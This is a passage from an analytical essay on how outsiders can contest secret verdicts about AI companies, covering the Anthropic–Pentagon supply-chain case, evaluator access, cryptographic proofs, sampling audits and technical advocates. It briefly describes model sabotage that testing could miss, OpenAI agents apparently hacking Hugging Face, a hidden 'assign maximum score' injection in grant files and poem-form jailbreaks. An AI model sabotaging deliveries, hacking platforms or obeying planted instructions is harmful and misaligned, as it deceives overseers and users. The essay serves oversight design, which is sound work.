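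Lin drew a weaker conclusion from similar facts. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The limits on military use were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

Whether an openly stated restriction can be a supply-chain risk depends on how the law defines the term. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read as referring to covert acts. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Frazier criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats that worried it (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). By this stage, much of the dispute was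 about what the law meant and how it applied to the case. Anthropic could argue these points because the statute, unlike the memo, had always been public.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under § 4713, although Lin ruled against the designation under § 3252.

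### What may the judges see that the company may not?

The reasons that Katsas summarised at the start of his opinion concerned Anthropic's own training methods and its dealings with the government, so the company already knew about them. A future challenger may face reasons based on facts it doesn't know. The 2018 law's section on judicial review (41 U.S.C. § 1327) entitles a company to the unclassified part of the record, except for privileged or otherwise protected material. The government submits classified evidence to the judges alone, and they may not release it to the company. The law does not provide for a special advocate.

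If Michael's claim about backdoors had been in a classified annex, the three judges reading it would have had no particular reason to know that Anthropic cannot update a model after delivering it. The people who knew this worked for Anthropic. A technically trained advocate with security clearance might have spotted the mistake. Before seeing the file, she might at least have asked the company a general question about how it delivers its models. If the Secretary limited disclosure under § 3252, even the judges might never read the annex.

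### Judging a black box

After abandoning its claim about models already in use, the government argued that Anthropic could alter the next model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views, and that the Pentagon might not notice because AI models are hard to inspect. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model and decides whether to use it. The Pentagon was also auditing the Anthropic software it already had, and did not claim to have found any tampering.

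Tests are less reassuring than this answer suggests. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 typical requests has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A double-blind evaluation would have the same weakness. Proof that the Pentagon was running the exact weights it had tested would not help either, because those weights would contain the flaw.

But the same is true of every AI supplier, so opacity alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Lin concluded that the only factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", which the government said it had lost because of the company's restrictions, questions and public statements.

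That makes the verdict a prediction, like a place on the No Fly List, and Anthropic cannot prove that it would never sabotage a model. Judges may also be reluctant to examine such predictions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

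Lin tested the prediction against the government's conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked about declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On the day the company received notice, Michael thought a contract was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin considered this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Much of her evidence came from meetings and emails in which Anthropic had taken part, so the company could have produced it even if the memo had stayed sealed. A company that had never dealt with the officials who judged it would not have had such evidence.

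### Two models offline for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Both models were back on 1 July. The department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justified the withdrawal or tell what had changed by July.

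Export-control law gives a company few ways to challenge such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to ask an American court to review an agency's reasoning. Lin relied on the Administrative Procedure Act to hold that the Pentagon's designation was arbitrary. A company subject to export controls can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but the argument about powers rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese textile company was unlikely to succeed with that argument.

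The time courts take is another obstacle. Lin issued her first, temporary order against the Pentagon 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even on an expedited schedule. A 19-day withdrawal could easily end before a judge had studied the evidence, and by then the company would have lost the sales and its customers would have had to find another model.

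The withdrawal came as the government was setting up a system for examining new models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, the Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. It also notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

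In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Participating developers may know how it works, but the public does not. In the invented refusal test, an outsider could at least read the 98% threshold. Here, if the government clears a model that later proves dangerous, she will have trouble finding out whether the testers missed something or the standard was too low.

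### When the verdict is favourable

A company has little reason to dispute a report that says its safeguards work. Outsiders who doubt the report depend on what the evaluators were able to examine and allowed to publish. In late 2026, two leading developers announced terms for evaluators' access and for what they can publish.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

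In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements have an important advantage over a sealed test, because people look at the evidence and can follow up on anything odd. For example, an evaluator could ask why an engineer had excluded some results, whereas an enclave program would check for this only if somebody had thought to include the check in advance.

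The limits on publication affect outsiders more than the evaluators. Someone who reads "the safeguards performed well" followed by a blacked-out sentence cannot tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an awkward exception. Anthropic's promise that redactions will be narrow reduces this risk, but a reader still has to trust that the company kept to it. Evaluators could help, without revealing any secrets, by marking every removal and stating whether the missing passage affected their conclusions.

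A delay can matter as much as a redaction when developers replace their models every few months. If a report on a model appears after its successor has gone on sale, the findings may be correct and fully public but too late to affect anyone's choice.

An agreed scope raises the problem of completeness again. Suppose an assessor examines how a company monitors its AI agents at work but has no access to the training runs. Every sentence of her report could be accurate, yet a reader who took it as a verdict on the whole company would be badly mistaken. METR works under both companies' arrangements, so even its own reports may differ in what it had access to and how freely it could publish.

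An outsider's options also vary with the kind of verdict:

| Verdict | Who is judged | What is or was hidden | From whom | Who can contest it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under § 3252 | Anthropic | The memo and determination, until after the company sued | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, in a federal trial court, unless the government limits disclosure |
| Exclusion under § 4713 | Anthropic | The determination, until 19 March; the law also allows secret classified evidence | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, at the Pentagon and then in the D.C. Circuit |
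| Export-control order of 12 June | Anthropic | The letter and any evidence behind it | The public | Anthropic, in court, on narrow grounds |
| Results under the federal testing framework | Developers of leading models | How the framework operates | The public | Unclear while the terms are secret |
| METR's reports on Anthropic | Anthropic | Passages that Anthropic redacts | Readers of the reports | Outsiders, through public criticism or tests of their own |
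| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | OpenAI | Confidential passages, and findings during any delay | Readers of the reports | Outsiders, through public criticism or tests of their own |

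## Can a challenge be built into the proof system?

An outsider who doubts a verdict about an AI company can usually only criticise it or run her own tests. Several researchers have proposed systems that would also answer her questions while keeping most of the evidence hidden. By the simulator argument, a zero-knowledge proof gives her no information beyond the truth of the statement it proves. A useful system therefore has to let her influence what is proved, or reveal some of the evidence to her or someone else.

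### Questions the challenger chooses

Stewart proposes that people rejected by an algorithm should have the right to test it, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. An applicant would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could then submit altered copies of her application and receive a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each. She would not see the model or anyone else's file.

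Suppose Aisha's bank lends to applicants who score at least 0.60, and it refused her with a score of 0.52. She enters her details as she knows them and gets 0.63, so the bank's file must be wrong somewhere. She then changes one input at a time. When she enters last year's salary, the score falls back to 0.52, so she has found the bank's mistake without seeing its file. Next she enters her current salary again, but as $30 an hour instead of $62,400 a year. The income is the same, but she scores 0.57 rather than 0.63.

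Under Stewart's criteria, the last result would be grounds for an appeal, because a change that should make no difference moved her across the pass mark. The bank could still win if it argued that people on hourly pay are riskier borrowers and an adjudicator decided that this justified the difference. Stewart's own example is a 58-year-old job applicant whose score rises from 0.42 to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011.

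The method is good at exposing false evidence and can provide a hint that a rule is inadequate, but it doesn't help someone like Yaojun, who would find no field for his thalassaemia.

A dishonest bank could make its test version more lenient than the real one. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and suggests surprise inspections, compulsory logs and penalties. A proof would be a stronger safeguard. If the bank seals its model before deciding any cases, it can prove that the sealed model gave Aisha 0.52 on the file the bank held. It can then attach to every answer she gets a proof that the answer came from the same sealed model. The sealed program must take the application as its only input, because another input could switch it into a test mode. Aisha could also use the seal to check whether she was questioning the version that had refused her.

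But Aisha's queries also reveal something about the model. Stewart would allow 50 queries per decision, arguing that so few cannot reveal the workings of a system with 10 to 50 inputs. That is plausible for a complicated model but not for a simple one. A scorecard that multiplies each of 30 inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant has only 31 unknown numbers, so 31 well-chosen queries that return exact scores would reveal them all. The bank could round the scores or answer only "approved" or "refused", but then Aisha would learn less too.

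### Testing hidden police software

Aisha can think of useful questions because she knows her own finances, but a defendant facing secret software used by the police usually needs an expert to think of them.

*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) starts from American cases in which police collected evidence with a modified peer-to-peer program, software for downloading files directly from other users' computers. Police want to hide how the program works so that suspects cannot learn to avoid it. American courts often let them, under a doctrine that the law review article *Law Enforcement Privilege* attacks with the line "You can't question a secret you haven't been told."

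Under the proposal, police would add a proof mechanism to the software. A defence expert could later challenge police claims about the program, and the police would answer with proofs that the expert could check independently. Bitan and colleagues built a proof of concept to show that this is technically feasible.

For example, a defendant might say that the program copied a file from a folder he had never shared, which could make the search illegal. If the police had sealed the program beforehand and recorded the messages between the two computers, they could prove that the sealed program, given those messages, had asked only for files that his computer was offering. The expert could also make up a series of messages and ask for proof of how the program would respond, much as Aisha tries out different salaries.

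Such answers would settle what the program did with the recorded messages, but not whether the recording was complete or whether the defendant, rather than his lodger, was at the keyboard. They would also reveal a little about how the program behaves. One trial might reveal almost nothing useful, but an expert who worked on dozens could eventually learn to recognise a police computer.

An expert who can only ask questions has to know what to ask. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to replace full disclosure with proofs should first consider whether this would lose "serendipitous value", meaning accidental discoveries. For example, FST, New York's DNA program, contained an undisclosed function, and an expert who had never seen the code would have had to suspect it existed before asking about it.

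Bamberger and colleagues sketch a system for programs like FST. A regulator tests the program and signs a description of it. The prosecutor then proves that a program with the regulator's signature produced the result from the DNA data. The court and the defendant check the proof, but the defendant doesn't ask any questions. This would at least force the regulator to define what it had approved. New York's regulator never specified whether a bug fix would need new approval, which apparently left the decision to staff at the medical examiner's office. But the defendant would still depend on the regulator's tests.

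Many defendants could not make full use of a right to ask questions. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) points out that the defence often lacks expert witnesses and access to software and data. Defence lawyers in the United States, for example, often cannot search for evidence of innocence in the national DNA databases that police can search for evidence of guilt.

Bitan and colleagues recognise that the existence of a proof mechanism could also affect cases in which nobody used it. A judge might ask why the police had not installed it and order them to disclose the code. Another might refuse to order disclosure whenever the police had installed it, which would leave some defendants worse off than they are now.

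### Checking sealed records at random

An inspector who checks records at random doesn't need to suspect anything in particular. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that uses such checks for rival countries that have agreed to limit AI.

Devices on a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting country. The data centre's owner would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. One of these computers would be trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They would repeat the AI calculation, check it against the agreed rules, and release a short answer only if they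 all reached the same result.

If a fraction p of the records break the rules, a randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 300, P is about 95%, as in the earlier example of a customer checking FlashProve replies. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten thousand. Inspection therefore takes little computing power. Cankaya calculates that, even with a proof system much slower than FlashProve, 100 graphics processors in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

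The formula assumes that every check detects any violation in front of it. If the checks miss half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. Random checks are also poor at finding rare violations. If only one record in a million breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random checks work best against someone who has to cheat often and cannot risk being caught even once.

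If six of the 985 "refusals" in the refusal test were mislabelled, an inspector who read 100 of the 985 at random would find at least one a little less than half the time. She would need to read about 390 for a 95% chance. A single wrong label would be a good reason to review the verdict, but she would have to find all six to overturn it.

A similar method can check a single calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider seals all the intermediate values from a run of the model, then opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full proof, but the guarantee is weaker and the opened values are no longer secret.

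Sampling can show that a record is false or that a calculation doesn't match it. Cankaya's design also helps show whether the records are complete, because its devices hash traffic whether or not the owner declares it, though they would miss traffic that bypasses them. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software. But when a check fails, they cannot tell immediately whether the owner cheated or a memory chip flipped a bit, so the countries would have to agree beforehand on how much more the owner must disclose after each kind of failure.

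### Opening the evidence on appeal

Another approach is to keep evidence from the challenger but open it to whoever hears her appeal. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* takes a step in this direction. A public agency runs its model in an enclave and hides the scoring rubric, so that applicants cannot write their proposals to suit it. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing:

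- a hash of the file the applicant submitted;
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read;
- a hash that identifies the model and the rubric;
- the time, and the model's scores and comments.

An applicant could hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page, so the agency's software strips out invisible content and records anything suspicious.

An applicant who appeals supplies her complaint and her original file. The appeal board can tell from the bundle whether the agency scored the wrong file, used an outdated rubric or changed a score afterwards. But the rubric never leaves the enclave, and the paper acknowledges that a flawed rubric would pass every check if the agency applied it consistently.

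Opening two more items would make an appeal much more useful. One is the cleaned-up text. If the software mistook a table of results for hidden content and deleted it, the applicant would notice at once. The text is her own proposal, so the agency has little reason to keep it from her.

The other is the rubric, which the agency could reveal to the board alone. The board could check it against the hash published in advance, then consider whether the rubric suited this proposal and whether it rewarded good science at all. But the board's explanations would leak parts of the rubric. If a decision mentioned that the rubric gives no credit for replications, next year's applicants would stop proposing them.

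### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An appeal board that cannot repeat a long calculation can still referee between two parties who have each done so. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a practical way to do this in 2011.

Suppose two parties run the same program on the same data and report different results. Their calculations start from the same state, so they must diverge at some step. To find it, a referee asks each party for a hash of the program's complete state halfway through. If the hashes match, she searches the second half, and otherwise the first. She repeats this until one step remains. Each round halves the search, so a calculation of 2^30 (about a billion) steps takes about 30 rounds. The parties then open the small piece of data that the disputed step uses, and she carries out that step herself. She will reach the right result as long as at least one party is honest.

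Verde, a 2025 system, applies the idea to machine learning. Two honest parties could disagree because different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Cankaya explains that Verde fixes the order of operations, which gives identical results on several kinds of Nvidia processor. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers.

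In the refusal test, a regulator could give the sealed files to a second laboratory. Suppose the second laboratory counts 979 refusals where the tester counted 985. Each laboratory seals its list of 1,000 labels in a Merkle tree. The referee compares the hashes of smaller and smaller groups of labels and finds a request they labelled differently within ten rounds. She reads that request and its answer while the other 999 stay sealed. If the laboratories differ on exactly six requests, she can settle the verdict by reading those six. She can rerun the program if one assigned the labels, but if people assigned them, she has to judge for herself, for example, whether an apology followed by a recipe is a refusal.

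An outside researcher could not take the second laboratory's place, because she has neither the requests nor the answers and so cannot calculate the halfway state. If she made up a hash, the search would end at a step for which she had no data to open, and she would lose. Refereed disputes are useful to someone who has the evidence and needs to convince a judge who doesn't. They also catch only errors that the two parties do not share. If both laboratories work from the same incomplete set of requests, they will agree and no dispute will arise.

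### Checking a hidden list

An outsider can still ask about something she already has. Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with those on a list. Newer designs would do this for encrypted pictures and keep the list secret from users. Critics fear that a government could quietly add other pictures to the list, such as photographs of a protest.

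In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer proposed three public checks for such systems. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the hidden list. The service could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it. Users would eventually find out if the system had wrongly flagged their pictures.

The second check lets an outsider test part of a secret rule. She submits the protest photograph and receives a proof that it is not on the list. But if the service accepted any picture, an offender could submit his collection and learn which items were listed, because the service could not prove that those were absent. The service therefore has to choose which pictures to accept, and a critic may not trust its choice.

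The third check helps people who would not otherwise know they had anything to contest, like those SyRI flagged in the Netherlands. It alerts a user to an error in her own case and reveals very little about the rest of the list.

Safety testers could borrow the second check. The woman whose former partner used a chatbot to track her phone could ask for proof that the sealed test included at least one request about stalking. The answer would reveal one of the test's topics. If she could also check whether the test included exact wordings, so could the company, which might eventually guess some of the requests.

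### Who sets the question budget?

An answer helps a challenger only if she could not have predicted it, so any helpful answer reveals something about the hidden evidence. No cryptographic technique can avoid this. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. If a model had failed only one of 1,000 requests, ten questions such as "Is it among the first 500?" would identify the failed request.

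Any such system therefore needs a limit on how much challengers may ask. Counting bits of information is a poor way to set it, because one bit about nerve agents may do more harm than fifty about the format of an address. Stewart offers the limit of 50 queries as a starting point for regulators to adjust as they learn how people use it.

Even a failed check can use up some of the budget. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting country could rig a computer it built to produce a wrong result. The three computers would then disagree and release nothing, and the missing answer would reveal one bit about the secret data. The two countries would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

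Neither the company nor the challenger can be trusted to set the query budget alone, since the company would want fewer queries and the challenger more. If all challengers share one budget, the company's friends could use it up with harmless queries. If each challenger has a separate budget, people can pool their answers, so 100 refused applicants with 50 queries each would have 5,000 in total.

Stewart treats pooling as a security risk and suggests flagging groups of applicants who submit identical sequences of changes. But Stewart also wants applicants to share their results to uncover patterns of discrimination, and submitting identical changes is a good way to do that because it allows a fair comparison. A competitor copying the model and a civil rights group testing it for bias could send the same queries. Software cannot tell them apart from the queries alone, so someone has to find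 out who they are and decide whether to let them continue.

### The smallest disclosure that would help

In the refusal test, the model answered 15 of the 20 requests about nerve agents and still passed, because the public statement was only "at least 980". Suppose the test covers 50 hazards with 20 requests each, and the tester sealed a hazard label with every request. Several additions to the statement are possible:

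| Added disclosure | What an outsider learns | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The exact count, 985 | Nothing about where the failures were | Very little |
| Whether every hazard reached its own pass mark | At least one hazard fell short | One bit, which does not identify the hazard |
| Pass or fail for each hazard | The model failed on nerve agents | A weak spot that an attacker could exploit |
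| The count for each hazard | The model refused only 5 of the 20 | How weak the spot is |
| The 15 requests it answered | What went wrong | Dangerous questions, which the tester could not use again |

The smallest addition that exposes the problem is the single yes-or-no answer on whether every hazard reached its pass mark. If the mark is 16 refusals out of 20, the relation R(x, w) must also require that, for every hazard h, the sum of G(q_i, a_i) over the requests labelled h is at least 16. The company cannot prove this, because the model refused only five requests about nerve agents.

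The regulator has to require this proof from every company in advance, because a company that couldn't produce it would otherwise publish the old one. The tester must also seal the hazard labels before the test, or it could relabel the failures to spread them over several hazards.

A pass mark of 16 would rarely fail a good model. A model that refuses 98% of requests on every hazard would fall below the mark on at least one hazard in only about one test in 500. The rule would nearly always catch a severe weakness, since a model that refuses half the requests on one hazard would reach the mark there less than 1% of the time. It would usually miss a moderate weakness, because a model that refuses 90% of those requests would reach the mark about 96% of the time.

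It is less clear whether the public should learn which hazard failed. Once the model is on sale, keeping the name secret gives limited protection, because an attacker could try all 50 topics in an afternoon. Before release, the regulator could publish the single answer, tell the company which hazard failed, and withhold the name from the public until the company fixes the problem.

A model that passes on all 50 hazards could still fail in a pattern nobody thought to label, such as answering dangerous requests when they are written as poems. Someone who read the failed requests would probably notice the pattern, but no proof about the hazard labels would reveal it.

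## Who could challenge the evidence and the rule on others' behalf?

A regulator that won't publish the failed requests could still let someone read them on behalf of the people who can't. That person could look for wrong labels, missing runs and patterns nobody had thought to label. People can usually dispute the rule without seeing the secret evidence, since anyone who reads the rule "at least 980 of 1,000" can criticise it before the first test.

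### What a technical advocate would need

An AI audit could appoint a technical advocate, modeled on the special advocate in British closed hearings. This would be an expert cleared to read the sealed test and assigned to look for faults in the verdict. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* includes an independent body that may act for an aggrieved applicant, but that body only verifies that the agency ran the evaluation as claimed. A technical advocate would also assess the quality of the evidence.

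An advocate would need the original records: the requests, the answers, the labels, the grading program and a log of every run. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditors only had to estimate whether each system treated different groups alike, which is one of the simplest tasks in the field, but thinning out or anonymising the individual records could still sharply increase their error rates. An advocate who received a thinned or anonymised sample might therefore challenge a sound verdict or miss a bad one. With the original records, she could check the requests against the seal C_T, so the tester could not substitute easier ones.

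The advocate would also need authority to order new tests. In summer 2026, three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days at the company and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. An advocate should be able to pursue any question the evidence raises, and new tests often take little work. If a model answers one in ten dangerous requests when they are written as poems, testing it with 30 new poems would expose at least one failure about 96% of the time.

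The hardest thing to arrange is for the advocate to talk to her client after she has seen the evidence. British special advocates generally need permission for this, because a careless question could expose an informant. A careless question about an AI test usually spoils only one of the tester's requests, so the rules can be looser. Suppose a company has failed with a count of 979, and one of the 21 requests its model answered concerns a chemical that may be harmless. The advocate could ask the company's chemists about ten chemicals, nine of them decoys. The chemists would learn that one of the ten might be in the test, but not which one. An official could check her messages for leaks, and they would go through unless the official objected within two days.

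The advocate should also have a duty to give her client a gist. For a company that failed, this might be the number of answers in dispute, their general topics and the grader's reason for each. An outsider could be told less, but should at least learn whether the problem lay in the count, the labels, the choice of requests or the rule. Otherwise she could not tell whether to gather more evidence or argue for a different rule.

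It is less clear whom the advocate should answer to. Under *Disclosure of sensitive material*, the part of Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 that created the role in civil cases, a special advocate represents a party's interests but is "not responsible to the party". The interests of an outsider who challenges a "pass" may differ from those of other outsiders, so the advocate should at least have to present the challenger's own argument. The British government has sometimes supported its special advocates badly, so the advocate would also need an office and a budget that neither the tester nor the regulator controls.

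### How the EU opens its file

European law already gives AI companies something similar. The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

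The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how a company can see the evidence before a fine:

1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has no access to the file before then.
2. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.
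3. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, hired by the company, can read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not tell the company what the hidden parts contain.
4. Within a week of getting access, these advisers can ask for a version of a document that the company itself may read. The Commission agrees only exceptionally, when the company could not otherwise defend itself properly.
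5. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

Unlike British special advocates, these advisers work for the company, and some of them can be engineers. But once they have read the file, they too cannot show a doubtful claim to the company's own engineers, who may be the only people able to correct it. They have a week to ask for a version those engineers can read, which is very little time if the file is large.

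The regulation is stricter about claims of secrecy. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to justify each redaction and describe what it covers. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This places the burden of justifying secrecy on the party that wants it and knows what the document says.

Outside scrutiny also has gaps. The Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers if disclosure would do more harm than good. The right of access doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, so a secret test that the panel wrote might never reach the advisers. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record the test. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, and therefore before anyone outside can see the file.

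Only the company facing the fine has access to the file. If the complaint came from another business that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that business's views before closing the case, but need not show it the evidence. Members of the public have no such right. The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information, so an outsider with new evidence has grounds to ask it to reopen the case, but cannot force it to. A draft of similar rules for AI systems would also open the file only to outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

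### Would an adjudicator or a rival auditor do better?

A regulator could give an adjudicator full access instead of using an advocate. This would be cheaper, and an adjudicator with technical training could read the disputed answers, question the company and change the verdict herself. But she would have to think of the challenger's arguments as well as judge them. Judge Brown was in this position when she read the government's secret filings about the No Fly List with nobody to argue against them.

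A second auditor could also repeat the work, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to inspect the quality of audits. If each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The gain is much smaller if they use the same requests and the same grader. The second auditor also has no duty to pursue the challenger's complaint, and may never hear of it.

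I would use an advocate to look for faults and an adjudicator to decide whether they matter. A second full audit makes sense when the dispute is about the whole method or when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it would waste money if only a handful of labels were disputed.

### What the assurance levels give a challenger

Brundage and colleagues make the best-developed case for letting auditors see inside AI companies. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Public information also rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test or whether it held back bad results.

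They worry especially about audits that are accurate about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. An auditor might examine the flagship model while a few large customers use a riskier version. A company might relax a filter the week after the audit. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A company might also protect its product well but its model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. To catch such problems, auditors need internal records, interviews with staff, and versions of the model with the safeguards removed.

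The framework has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be. The last column of this table adds what a challenger might do with each level.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she can still miss | Rough cost | What a challenger could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks, with a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Which of the company's statements did nobody check? |
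| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | What was left out of the sample? |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | What has changed since the last finding? |
| AAL-4 | Continuously checks for deliberate deception, using several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Did the teams disagree? |

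Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. As of January 2026, they did not consider the top two levels feasible, and they stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

A higher assurance level gives the auditor more evidence, but not necessarily the challenger. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. The company could correct mistakes in the draft and take unresolved disputes to arbitration, but the proposal gives outsiders no equivalent. An AAL-4 audit with a one-paragraph summary could therefore be harder to dispute than an AAL-1 audit that explains its methods in detail.

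The levels would still help, because a reader who sees that an audit was at AAL-1 can tell that the auditor largely took the company's word about its other systems, and so has good reason to ask for more. The framework also calls for records detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps, and a technical advocate would need those records. The simplest improvement would be for each report to state who may challenge it, by when, and what they may see.

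### If the evidence stays closed

The regulator needs a rule for cases where the holder of the evidence refuses to show it even to a cleared advocate. One option is an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt whoever withheld it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw this inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the company disagrees.

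The inference should depend on who is asking, since a tester has a good reason to hide nerve agent requests from a journalist but not from a chemist with the right clearance.

In the refusal test, an adverse inference could also go too far. If the tester refused to open a "fail" at 979 and the regulator therefore assumed the disputed labels were wrong, one label would be enough to put an unsafe model on sale. Letting the verdict lapse would be safer. The regulator would treat the model as untested, keep any restrictions in place and order a new test within, say, 30 days. A "pass" would lapse in the same way if the company or the tester refused to let an outsider's advocate examine it.

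Another possible rule makes the party with the secret choose between showing it to the other side's expert and not relying on it. In an English lawsuit, Google wanted to rely on confidential evidence that the other side's expert could not see. The judge told Google to let the expert read the evidence or withdraw it for that stage of the case. Laird and Milewski, who describe the case, think courts will rarely bar a party's expert from seeing trade secrets.

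A verdict should also lapse when what it describes changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. They also propose that a material change automatically downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. A challenger would then only have to show that the company had changed the model, which a proof of the running version could reveal. There is no agreed threshold for a material change yet, so the regulator would have to set one in advance.

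### Challenging the rule

Anyone challenging the rule should start with the exact statement the company will prove. For the refusal test, that statement includes the seals, the grading program, the threshold, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the threshold applies to each hazard or only to the total.

The regulator should publish this statement before anyone takes the test. American agencies usually make rules by "notice and comment", which means they publish a draft, invite public comments, and answer the significant objections before finalizing it. A safety regulator could include examples of results that would pass, including ones people might object to. Few people would notice from the formula that a model could answer every nerve agent request and still pass, but most would object if they saw it in an example.

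The European Commission invited comments on its draft rules for AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It supported the safeguards for access to the file but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The group could make that argument without seeing any company's file.

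People also need a way to challenge a rule after it takes effect. American federal courts generally hear only people who can show that a decision has injured them, which would exclude most researchers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists a much wider range of challengers, including campaign groups acting for the public, trade unions, industry associations and regulators. A safety regulator could let any of them ask for a review if they brought evidence that others could reproduce. The researcher whose 500 requests produced a refusal rate of only 94% would qualify.

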